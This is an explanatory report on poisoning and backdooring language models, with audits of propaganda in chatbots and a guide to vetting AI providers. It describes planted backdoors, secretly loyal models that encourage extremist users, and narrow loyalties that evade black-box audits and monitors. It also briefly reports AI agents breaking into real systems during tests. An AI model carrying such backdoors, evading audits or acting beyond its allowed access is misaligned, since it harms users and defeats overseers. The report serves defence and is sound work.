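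Because the planted line only printed a harmless word, the 39.6% measures how often the model reproduced that line, not how often it wrote insecure code. The attack needed about 260 examples to have any effect, ten times the smallest dose that worked on opinions about Biden. It was also weaker in a larger, 13-billion-parameter model. The researchers suggest that the line was hard to learn partly because it was unrelated to the user's request. A real security flaw might be easier to teach, since it can be a plausible way of doing what the user asked. Later experiments used more harmful payloads with narrower triggers, including the year backdoor from *Sleeper Agents* and the download command that Hu and colleagues taught their coding agents.

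Programmers often publish insecure code by mistake, so a planted flaw looks like an accidental one. Filters are little help, since those for StarCoder2 let through nearly all of the deliberately faulty code from Poison Fountain. But code has an advantage over opinions because a reviewer or a security scanner can examine it before anyone runs it, and can reject a flaw without knowing whether somebody planted it.

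### The Pravda network

The best-known allegation of large-scale poisoning concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites unrelated to the Russian newspaper. A French government agency exposed it in February 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes 150 sites that repost material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 and 6.3 million in 2025.

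Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suspected that the sites were meant more for AI models than for human readers, and called this LLM grooming. Their article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, describes influence over chatbots as the network's "potential intent", which is more cautious than much of the later coverage.

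*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025) reported that ten chatbots audited by NewsGuard repeated a Moscow-based network's false claims about 33% of the time. The chatbots debunked the claims in 48.2% of cases and gave inconclusive answers in the remaining 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

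These figures do not show that the network poisoned any model's training. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network had infiltrated the chatbots' "retrieved data". A chatbot with live search can repeat and cite a page that was never in its training data. The Decoder reports, for example, that Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and then began to cite the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. The most likely explanation is that Microsoft blocked the sites as search sources and Copilot's search then found the same claims on VK.

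Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed both the size of the problem and its cause. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, only 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. All the citations came in response to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia, rather than broad ones, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine.

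They attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever exists. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for using obscure ones designed to evade safety filters. Differences in the prompts or in the choice of chatbots could account for much of the gap between 33% and 5%.

Their argument against grooming, that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations across all kinds of questions, is less convincing. If Yan and colleagues are right that a model is easier to slant on subjects that are rare in its training data, the effects of poisoned training would also appear mainly on obscure questions. Only four of the 416 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so 17 false answers had no such link. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the false answers and never cited the network. Those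 answers could have come from training data, other websites or the model's own invention, and the audit did not separate these causes.

Later audits mostly measured live search. In April 2026, NewsGuard tested Claude on false claims that had circulated since January. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) report in *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims in response to three of 20 prompts that imitated typical users, and cited Russian state-affiliated media each time. They call this a sharp increase over earlier audits, but with so few prompts the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. They also quote a researcher who suggests that news coverage of the network may have raised its sites in search rankings.

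NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda. They did surprisingly well* (2026) describes a July test with NewsGuard in which six chatbots with web access answered 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search engines. NPR counted a search engine as failing when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood.

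The network could still have affected training. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) identifies Wikipedia articles that cite the network's sites as one possible route, although a citation adds only the sentence it supports to Wikipedia, not the whole propaganda article. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded the network's domains from the training data, but this does not remove copies of the same claims on other sites.

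There is some evidence that propaganda a government publishes for its own citizens can also slant models. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government and leaders more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to the government's control of the media, and found a similar pattern for other countries with little press freedom. A biased answer is therefore weak evidence of a deliberate attack on AI. The model's developer may also have introduced the slant.

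### Finding the cause of a false answer

In NewsGuard's test, Claude repeated the false claim that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally after medical treatment, and it cited a Pravda site. A tester can narrow down the causes of such an answer with four checks.

The tester should first turn off search in the product's settings or use the model through an interface without search tools, then start a new session with no saved memory or connected documents. Asking the model not to search is less reliable. If the claim disappears, it probably came from search. If it remains, the model either learned it in training or made it up. The tester should repeat the test several times because answers vary. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, repeated runs of Gemini gave different answers about 17% of the time on whether to support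 a false claim.

Next, the tester can compare versions of the model. A version trained before the claim first appeared cannot have learned it, so if that version makes the same claim without search, the model is probably guessing or agreeing with the question. An error that first appears in a newer version may come from new training data or from something else the developer changed. If only a fine-tuned version has the error, the tester can check the fine-tuning data first. An error shared by models from several developers suggests a widespread mistake or a common source, which could itself be poisoned.

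The wording of the question also matters. "Did *Le Point* report this?" is neutral, but "Why are these soldiers staying illegally?" assumes that the claim is true, and a model that fails only on the second may be repeating the user's assumption. To check for a suspected slant, the tester should ask many neutral questions about the topic, then the same questions about a similar person or company. A difference that persists across wordings is more informative than any single answer. Asking in another language also helps, since the model may have learned from different sources in that language.

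Finally, the tester should look for the source text. If the chatbot cites pages, the tester should check them, because they may not support the answer. NPR cites a study in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI search summaries lacked support in the pages cited. For a claim that the chatbot still makes with search turned off, the tester can look for distinctive sentences on the web or, for an open-data model, in the training corpus. A match published before training shows where the model could have learned the claim. Many near-identical copies that appeared on unrelated sites at about the same time suggest a campaign, but they do not prove that it targeted the model. A failed search is only weak evidence that no source exists, because the model may have learned the claim from differently worded text, and only the developer can search the training data of most commercial models.

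## What a trusted provider can and cannot prevent

When a chatbot gives a false answer, its provider can search the training data for the cause, which most customers cannot do. A provider can also choose its data sources, limit who may change the data, examine the model's weights and replace a bad model for everyone at once. How much these measures help depends on how the poisoned data gets in.

| Route | What a careful provider can do | Evidence that it works | What remains |
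|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web text | Select sources, filter pages, search the corpus | Moderate. Some filters removed nearly all of one protest project's text | Plausible prose gets through, and providers share much of the same web |
| Bought or contracted data | Cap each contributor's share, check samples, keep fingerprints of approved files | Moderate for preference data, thin for the rest | The contractor's own security, and contractors that serve several providers |
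| An insider | Require a second person's approval, log changes, scan the data | Small experiments on scanning, very little on access controls | Skilled insiders, especially those with a state behind them |
| Theft or tampering before release | Restrict access, fingerprint the final weights, check every copy in use | Strong for changes made after the fingerprint | Earlier changes, and stolen plans that help a later attacker |
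| The provider's own intent | Let outsiders inspect its data and weights | Almost none | The customer has to take the provider's word |
| The customer's fine-tuning data | Screen uploads and test the resulting model | Some success with openly harmful examples | Slanted opinions and narrow triggers |

No published study appears to compare how often models from vetted and unvetted suppliers are poisoned. Such a study would need a reliable test for poisoning, and no current test is reliable enough. The case for a trusted provider therefore relies on experiments with individual safeguards and on reasoning about who has access to what.

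### Web text that many providers share

Changing provider does not remove a customer's exposure to the public web. According to ExecutiveGov, a US trade publication, commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude learn partly from public information, and the Pentagon now uses commercial models through its GenAI.mil platform. A poisoned page that reaches Common Crawl could end up in several companies' training data.

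Providers differ in how they clean that text. The closest to a measured comparison is the test of Poison Fountain's protest text. Based on its results, the protesters would have to plant about 500 times as many documents to get the same number past DCLM's cleaning steps as past C4's. However, most of the rejections came from one formatting rule, which ordinary prose would satisfy.

Clean post-training may not remove poison that gets through the earlier stages, since the strongest backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted survived it. Ordinary tests of the finished agents did not reveal the poisoning. On a set of command-line tasks, the 4-billion-parameter models trained on the poisoned prose got the start of the command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for a clean model.

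A provider has a bigger advantage once someone suspects a particular claim or command. It can search the corpus, find the source of the text, and leave that source out of the next training run. Without that suspicion, finding a few hundred poisoned documents among billions is as hard for the provider as for anyone else.

### Contractors and the Mercor breach

Providers also buy data from companies that hire people to write and grade examples. Far fewer strangers contribute to this data than to a web crawl, and the provider can inspect what it buys. Experiments by Rando and Tramèr suggest that limiting each person's share of preference data also makes it much harder to poison. But the provider still depends on its supplier's security.

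In March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*). A second group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, and it published samples. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, reports an alleged asking price of $1 million for a copy, less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day. He adds that it was unclear how much of the stolen material was training data.

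The reports describe exposed data, but none gives evidence that anyone altered it. Nolan mentions unconfirmed claims that the breach compromised datasets belonging to Mercor's customers. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) is mainly about the developers' secret training methods. Social Media Today's *Meta pauses all contracts with Mercor after breach* suggests that the attack "could have compromised data integrity", but gives no sign that it did. The word "poisoned" in the coverage can mislead. In TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), for example, it describes the malicious LiteLLM update rather than any training data.

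This does not prove that the data stayed intact. The malicious code collected login credentials, and a stolen login can let an intruder change files as well as copy them. A provider can check only if it kept copies or fingerprints of the data from before the breach. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and according to The Next Web, OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. Because these three competing developers used the same contractor, a customer who compares two of their models to catch a planted error could find the same error in both.

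### Insiders and secretly loyal models

An employee who can edit post-training data does not have to get past web filters and, unlike an outsider who posts text on the web, may also control when the model sees the poison. In fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, this timing mattered because later clean examples mostly erased the effect of poison placed first, but poison placed last could succeed.

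A provider can require a second person to approve changes to data and training code, and can keep a log that no single employee can edit. There is little public evidence on how well these measures work against a determined insider. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers have acknowledged they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as people working with a foreign intelligence service. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that several states will have covert access to the leading companies by the time AI research is automated. This is one writer's forecast, and the essay reports no known case.

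An insider might also corrupt the tools meant to catch poison. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which Bowers and colleagues (2026) used 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples to plant a backdoor in a constitutional classifier, a separate model that screens a chatbot's conversations for harmful content. The classifier lost so little of its ordinary effectiveness that testers could miss the change.

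Some of this research concerns secret loyalties, a more ambitious payload than a single command. Forethought, a research organisation, summarises the definition of a secret loyalty as an undisclosed tendency, which someone has deliberately given a model, to advance the interests of a particular actor, called the principal. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues classify these loyalties by how broad their activating conditions are and how freely the model chooses what to do. The coding assistant that downloads a script when it sees a file path is narrow in both respects. A model that judged for itself when and how to help its principal would be broad in both, but it is an open question whether anyone could build one with current methods. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers the extreme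 case, in which loyal models help someone seize power.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could find narrow secret loyalties. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the models encouraged the user to act. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not, and at most 1% of conversations about other politicians.

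The first set of audits examined only the model's output, using five methods that included asking the model about its loyalties, beginning its answers for it, and having it write both sides of a conversation. None of the methods revealed the loyalty when the auditors did not know which politician to ask about, even if they knew what kind of user activated it. When they knew the politician, they revealed the loyalty in at most 17% of attempts. Even when an auditor had full knowledge of the loyalty, loyal-looking answers did not prove that it existed. An automated auditor drew such answers from the smallest Qwen model in 70% of its conversations before the model had received any loyalty training.

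Lamerton and Roger then examined the training data, as a provider could. They mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate 100 randomly sampled conversations from each mixture on a five-point scale of concern. The last column of the table shows how many poisoned conversations such a sample would contain on average.

| Poison rate | Conversations given the top rating | Poisoned ones among them | Poisoned ones expected in the sample |
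|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 6.3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 3.1 |

The monitor found some poison every time, whereas no conversation with the model had revealed any without a hint about the politician. But the numbers are tiny, the monitor probably missed more than half of the poison, and it gave the top rating to two harmless conversations in each sample. A real dataset may also contain much less poison. If 100 of 100,000 conversations were poisoned, and the monitor caught 40% of those and wrongly flagged 2% of the others, reviewers would have to read about 2,000 conversations to find 40 poisoned ones. The other 60 would remain in the dataset.

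That is still feasible for a large company, and one confirmed example is enough to start an investigation. However, the poison in this experiment was easy to recognise because it encouraged political violence. Lamerton and Roger warn that subtler methods, such as subliminal learning, might evade the monitor completely.

The experiment also suggests that instilling a loyalty takes more poisoned data than instilling a simple backdoor. Lamerton and Roger trained a model to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence, and it did so every time after about 900 examples. Instilling the loyalty took the whole training file of about 60,000 conversations. An insider who wants flexible behaviour may therefore have to leave much more evidence for colleagues to find.

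A provider can also examine the model's internal activity. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which simple measurements of this activity detected backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents*. They did not try these measurements on their own models, so it is unclear whether they would reveal a secret loyalty.

### Theft and tampering before release

Intruders who steal a model or its code do not necessarily change it. In September 2026, code that appeared to come from Mistral, a French developer, went on sale. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that the company denied a new breach and that the code looked much like material leaked in May. A customer of a company in this position should ask whether the intruders could write to its systems, which might let them plant a backdoor.

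Stolen code can still make later poisoning easier, because it may reveal the developer's chat format, training recipe and filters.

After training, a provider can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights and check that every server runs a matching copy. This check reliably exposes any later change, as long as an intruder cannot also replace the fingerprint. It cannot detect a backdoor learned during training, because the provider took the fingerprint from weights that were already poisoned. Customers of a hosted model cannot run the check because they never receive the weights.

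### When the provider is the source of harm

All these controls depend on the provider wanting a clean model. It may instead want one that favours its own products, satisfies a government or repeats its owner's opinions. A dishonest provider can have the same locks, logs and approval rules as an honest one and still approve the changes that produce such a model.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a similar problem in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). His example was a compiler, the program that turns the source code people write into instructions a computer can run. *Ken Thompson's "cc hack"*, a short account of the lecture, explains the two changes he made to the compiler. The first made it add a backdoor that let him in whenever it processed the Unix login program. The second made it add both changes whenever it processed a new version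 of the compiler. The compiler's source code no longer had to contain any trace of the attack, so a person could read all of it, find nothing wrong, rebuild the compiler from it and still get the backdoor.

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code makes it safe to run code from someone untrustworthy (reprinted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson*, 2015). He suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may be more important.

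For a language model, the training data and code correspond to the source code, and the weights correspond to the compiled program. The customer of a hosted model sees neither. Thompson's second change also has a parallel, because developers use existing models to write, rewrite and grade the training data for new ones. Experiments on subliminal learning show that a hidden trait can pass from one model to another through text that looks harmless. Nobody has shown a backdoor passing down several generations of a commercial model this way, but if one did, reading the new training data might not reveal it.

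Software engineers can check a suspect compiler by rebuilding it with the help of a second, independent compiler and comparing the results. Model customers have no equivalent check. Retraining a large model is expensive, and two runs on the same data normally produce different weights, so a difference between them would not prove that the data had been poisoned.

### DeepSeek and other Chinese models

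Suspicion of providers has centred on Chinese companies, and in particular on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant phrases about who the code was for. The model did each task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, giving 250 answers per version.

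The answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentioning the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure. When the code was for Falun Gong, the model refused to write it in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the program in detail. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so these refusals could not have come from a filter on DeepSeek's servers.

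The rise for Tibet is 8.2 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Each figure is based on 250 answers, so chance alone can produce differences of several points, and a striking result picked from 120 comparisons is likely to overstate the effect. The scoring adds some uncertainty because it was done by a language model, which was 91% accurate on 85 answers that a person also scored. CrowdStrike gives no rates for other models under the same political prompts, so it is hard to judge how unusual DeepSeek-R1 is.

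CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It points out that Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and that training the model to comply could have taught it to associate certain groups with something bad. Worse code would then be an accidental side effect, much like emergent misalignment. The model might also have learned these associations from Chinese web text, or it might perform worse in any politically charged setting. A deliberate backdoor would fit the results too, but they don't favour it over the other explanations.

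In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. Agents using the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than those using leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. Under a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

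These are good reasons to be careful with DeepSeek's models, but they are not evidence of poisoning. Diverting an agent is a form of prompt injection, which does not depend on poisoned training data. A backdoored model could also do well on all of these tests.

Later evaluations were more mixed. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. A model could pick up such a difference from Chinese-language media without anyone targeting it, but the developer's efforts to follow Chinese law could also produce it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reported that none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on that Chinese model. GLM-5.2 also resisted tailored attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not for as long as closed American ones. CAISI tested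 the American models with their providers' additional safeguards switched on but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so those safeguards may explain part of the remaining gap.

The evaluations also serve a political purpose. The White House directed CAISI to study Chinese models, and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the DeepSeek results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements may be sound, but a test for Communist Party narratives will not reveal a slant toward an American company or politician. A provider's nationality is a poor substitute for evidence about its conduct. Kwon and colleagues report that one deployed frontier model systematically consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses DeepSeek alongside Grok, a model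 from Elon Musk's American company xAI.

### Corrections, updates and shared failures

If a customer fine-tunes a hosted model on poisoned examples, the provider can do little beyond screening the data and disabling the fine-tuned model, as OpenAI did with some of the models Bowen and colleagues tested.

After a model's release, the main advantage of hosting is that the provider can withdraw it. A developer that discovers a backdoor in an open-weight model can publish a warning and a new version, but the old copies keep working on other people's machines. A hosting provider can move every customer to an earlier model the same day. It can also block a known payload, such as a particular download command, while it trains a replacement, but it can take either step only after someone discovers the problem.

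The same central control can spread a problem quickly. Users download LiteLLM millions of times a day, according to Nolan, and the malicious code reached thousands of companies even though it was gone within hours of its discovery. A provider that updates a hosted model can likewise change the behaviour of every customer's system at once, and may not announce it. A hospital that tested a model in March could be using a different one in June under the same name. The hospital cannot compare the two models' files, and if the provider has withdrawn the old model, it cannot compare their answers either. It also cannot easily tell whether it receives the same model as other customers.

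Liability gives a provider another reason to be careful, since a known company with assets is easier to sue than an anonymous uploader. How liability would work for poisoning is still largely unclear. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) mentions at least seven class actions against Mercor, but they concern the privacy and treatment of its workers. A customer suing over a poisoned model would probably have to show that the poison caused the harm and that the provider should have prevented it. The best evidence for both would be the training data and weights, which the provider holds.

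Customers who rely on one provider share its failures. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a different supplier, and each supplier has a 1% chance of shipping a poisoned model in a given year. In a typical year, about ten hospitals will receive one. If all the hospitals move to one careful provider with a 0.5% chance, each halves its risk, but about once in 200 years all 1,000 are affected together. A single hospital and a health ministry could therefore reasonably disagree about the same provider.

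Competing providers can share failures too. In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real computer systems during security tests run by the same contractor, Irregular. Irregular attributed the incidents to one fault in its test environment and would not say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). The incidents did not involve poisoned data, but a customer who bought from two of these companies to spread the risk would have been exposed to the same contractor through both.

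## How to vet a provider

Vetting a provider means gathering evidence about how the provider works and checking as much of it as possible. The six steps are to define the use and the worst plausible harm, identify every company involved, request evidence, test the answers, write the contract, and review the decision whenever the model changes.

### The use and the worst harm

The customer should first write down what the model will read, what it will produce, and what happens if nobody checks the output. A school that drafts quiz questions with a chatbot risks some wrong or slanted questions, which a teacher can correct. A bank whose coding agent can run commands risks letting an outsider into its systems, so even a backdoor that rarely works is a serious threat. A shop whose chatbot recommends products risks a slight preference for one brand, which no single shopper would notice.

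These uses need different amounts of vetting. The school can rely on published documents and standard terms. The bank needs detailed evidence about insiders and backdoor tests, and the shop should concentrate on data sources and on how the model treats rival brands. Asking who would benefit from the harm also helps, since a thief, a competitor and a government would probably attack in different ways.

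### Every company in the chain

The company that sells an AI product is often only one of several that can change how it behaves. Suppose an insurer buys a claims assistant from a software company. That company may rent the model from a specialist that fine-tuned another developer's open-weight model and runs it on a cloud company's servers. The developer and the specialist can both alter the weights. The cloud company can serve a compressed copy, and the software company can rewrite the model's hidden instructions or switch to another model. The insurer should list each company, what it can change, and whether it has to tell anyone when it does.

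EU law helps a little with this list. Developers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has a field for "model dependencies", where a company that modified someone else's model names the original. That company's summary only has to cover the data it added, so a customer needs the summary for every model in the chain. A company that changes a model only slightly may not count as a provider under the law, and may publish no summary.

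Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives "Not applicable" in this field, which covers only modified models. Developers disclose training on text written by another model in a separate part of the form, on synthetic data. A customer should read both parts, because traits can pass between models through generated text.

### Questions to ask, and how to check the answers

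The customer should send the same written questions to each company in the chain and ask for the documents behind the answers.

| Subject | Strong answer | Weak answer | What would verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources and filtering | Sources for each training stage, the filters for each, and results on planted test examples | A general statement that the data is high quality | The test report, including what the filters missed |
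| Contractor controls | Names of the firms, a cap on each person's share, fingerprints of approved files | A code of conduct that contractors sign | An audit of one contractor, and fingerprints that match the files used in training |
| Access logs | Two people approve each change to data, code or weights, and neither can edit the log | Only authorised staff have access | Changes that the customer or an auditor picks and traces to the people who approved them |
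| Tests for backdoors | The methods, the versions tested and the known failures | The model passed its safety tests | A trial in which outsiders planted backdoors for the provider to find |
| Outside evaluation | Named evaluators with access to weights and data, who are free to publish | A logo or a favourable quotation | The evaluators' own report |
| Incident history | Dated incidents, with whether intruders could change files and how the provider checked | There have been no incidents | Press reports, court records and outside investigations |
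| Version pinning | A dated version that stays the same until a stated day | Customers always get the newest model | The same prompts, repeated on a schedule |
| Notice of changes | Several weeks' notice, a list of changes, and a period with both versions available | A blog post on release day | The notices for the last three changes |
| Training on customer data | None without consent, and the rule covers ratings and bug reports | The company respects privacy | The contract, the account settings and the EU summary's section on user data |

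A description of a filter means little without a test. One good test is to plant harmless altered examples in the data and count how many the filter catches. If it catches all n of them, the customer can be 95% confident that it misses less than this share of similar poison:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A provider that catches all 50 planted examples in a test might still miss up to 5.8% of such examples, and the limit falls to 1.0% if it catches 300 out of 300. The result applies only to the kind of poison the testers planted, so the customer should ask what the examples looked like and who wrote them.

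The customer should choose which changes to examine in the access logs, because a provider will pick changes with tidy records. A large provider is unlikely to open its logs to every customer, but an independent auditor could choose and check a sample on behalf of all of them.

A provider that admits some failures in its backdoor tests is more believable than one that claims a perfect record, since no current method finds every backdoor. The value of an outside evaluation depends on how much access the evaluators had. The audits by Lamerton and Roger showed that a favourable report from evaluators who only had chat access is weak evidence that a model has no narrow backdoor.

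A clean incident history may only mean that a company does not look for incidents. A detailed account of an incident is more useful, even when it is unflattering. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. OpenAI wrote that, judging by tests it ran afterwards, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. The incident did not involve poisoned data, but the claim is specific enough to check. A customer can ask to see the tests and ask whether anyone outside the company has repeated them.

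### What the official guidance covers

The most detailed government advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It advises customers to be cautious about any model whose developer gives no assurances about its data, and to strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that the model is free from "known compromised data".

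Because of the word "known," an honest provider could sign the certificate without ever having looked for poison. A customer should therefore ask the provider to search for poison as well as sign the certificate. NSA also recommends that providers give evidence that their filters work, such as test results, but it calls filtering a "best-effort endeavor" and considers it impractical to prescribe exact methods.

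A developer should keep its training data in a signed database that records every change and prevents anyone from altering old entries. The person who makes a change should sign it. The developer should verify the database before each training run and abort the run if the check fails. A customer can ask for the record of that check for the model version it is buying.

The NSA also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them, but experiments by Souly and colleagues later that year suggested that this does little good. The guidance also suggests trusting web content only when it appears on many sites. That would stop someone who buys a single lapsed domain, but it could help someone who posts the same claim in comments on thousands of sites.

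Vassilev and colleagues (NIST, 2025) warn that finding poisoned data in a large training corpus may be very difficult, so a provider's claim to have removed all of it is weak assurance. Their taxonomy classifies attacks and defences and is not a buyer's checklist, but any customer can follow its advice to treat the model as an untrusted part of the system and limit the damage its output can do.

OWASP is a non-profit that publishes software security advice. Its *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* recommends vetting data vendors rigorously and recording where data came from in a machine-readable inventory, which a customer can ask to see. Much of the other advice is for people who train models. For example, a customer of a hosted model cannot watch the training loss (a measure of the model's errors during training) for signs of poisoning, but can compare the model's answers with trusted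 sources, as OWASP also advises. OWASP mistakenly lists federated learning, which is actually a way of training on data that stays in several places, among techniques for testing a model.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) names data poisoning as one of the risks that distinguish AI from other software. The code is voluntary, and the government intends it to form the basis of a standard from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body.

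### ISO 42001 and SOC 2

Providers often answer security questions with a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company certified to it has shown an auditor that it assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its procedures. A SOC 2 report contains an independent accountant's opinion on a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, related subjects such as confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

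Both audits are useful evidence that a company follows its procedures, but they do not show that a model is clean. Auditors can confirm that two people approved every change to a dataset without knowing whether the dataset was already poisoned when it arrived. Neither audit normally includes a search for backdoors in the weights.

A SOC 2 report may cover the service that customers log in to but not the computers that trained the model. It may also exclude the provider's own suppliers, such as the firm whose contractors write training examples. The customer should ask for the full Type 2 report and read the description of the system, the exclusions and the list of controls that failed, none of which appear on a website badge.

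### EU rules and outside evaluators

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can require a provider to correct its training-content summary, and a provider that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

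Even a complete summary contains little evidence about poisoning. Under the European Commission's template, a large developer lists the top 10% of the websites it crawled, by the amount of content taken. It doesn't have to give the exact mix of sources or name private datasets that are not publicly known. The form has a question about removing illegal content but none about looking for tampered data. The summary would probably not reveal a campaign of planted comments on thousands of small sites.

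The EU's code of practice is more relevant. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the law. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. According to the March 2026 version of the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the American signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI had signed only the safety chapter.

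Signatories agree to reduce the risk of sabotage by checking training data for signs of tampering, or to achieve the same aim in another way. They also agree to run background checks on employees and contractors who could access unreleased weights. The chapter doesn't specify how or how often a signatory should check the data, so a customer can ask the provider. A customer can also ask which attackers the provider's security plan covers, because each signatory sets its own security goal. The chapter defines a non-state attacker as about ten skilled people with up to €1 million, but a foreign intelligence service could spend far more.

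The security commitments do not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief could download a better model for free, but less sense for poisoning, because a hospital might still use the weaker model every day.

Signatories report on their safety measures to the AI Office, not to customers. A customer can ask the provider for a copy or summary of the report, and can also ask whether the AI Office has requested information about the provider's security. The chapter generally requires independent evaluators for new models and gives them some protection: a company cannot normally delay their findings for more than 30 business days. But the evaluations concern dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a customer cannot assume that anyone checked the model for poisoning.

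In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. This could give outsiders the access they need to search for poisoning. Until the evaluators publish their terms of access and some results, a customer vetting either company should not count its pledge as evidence.

### What leading providers publish

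When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, which is a report on the model's training, tests and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 has sections on training data and on crowd workers, the people who do small paid tasks for AI developers. A customer with questions about data sources and contractors can start there.

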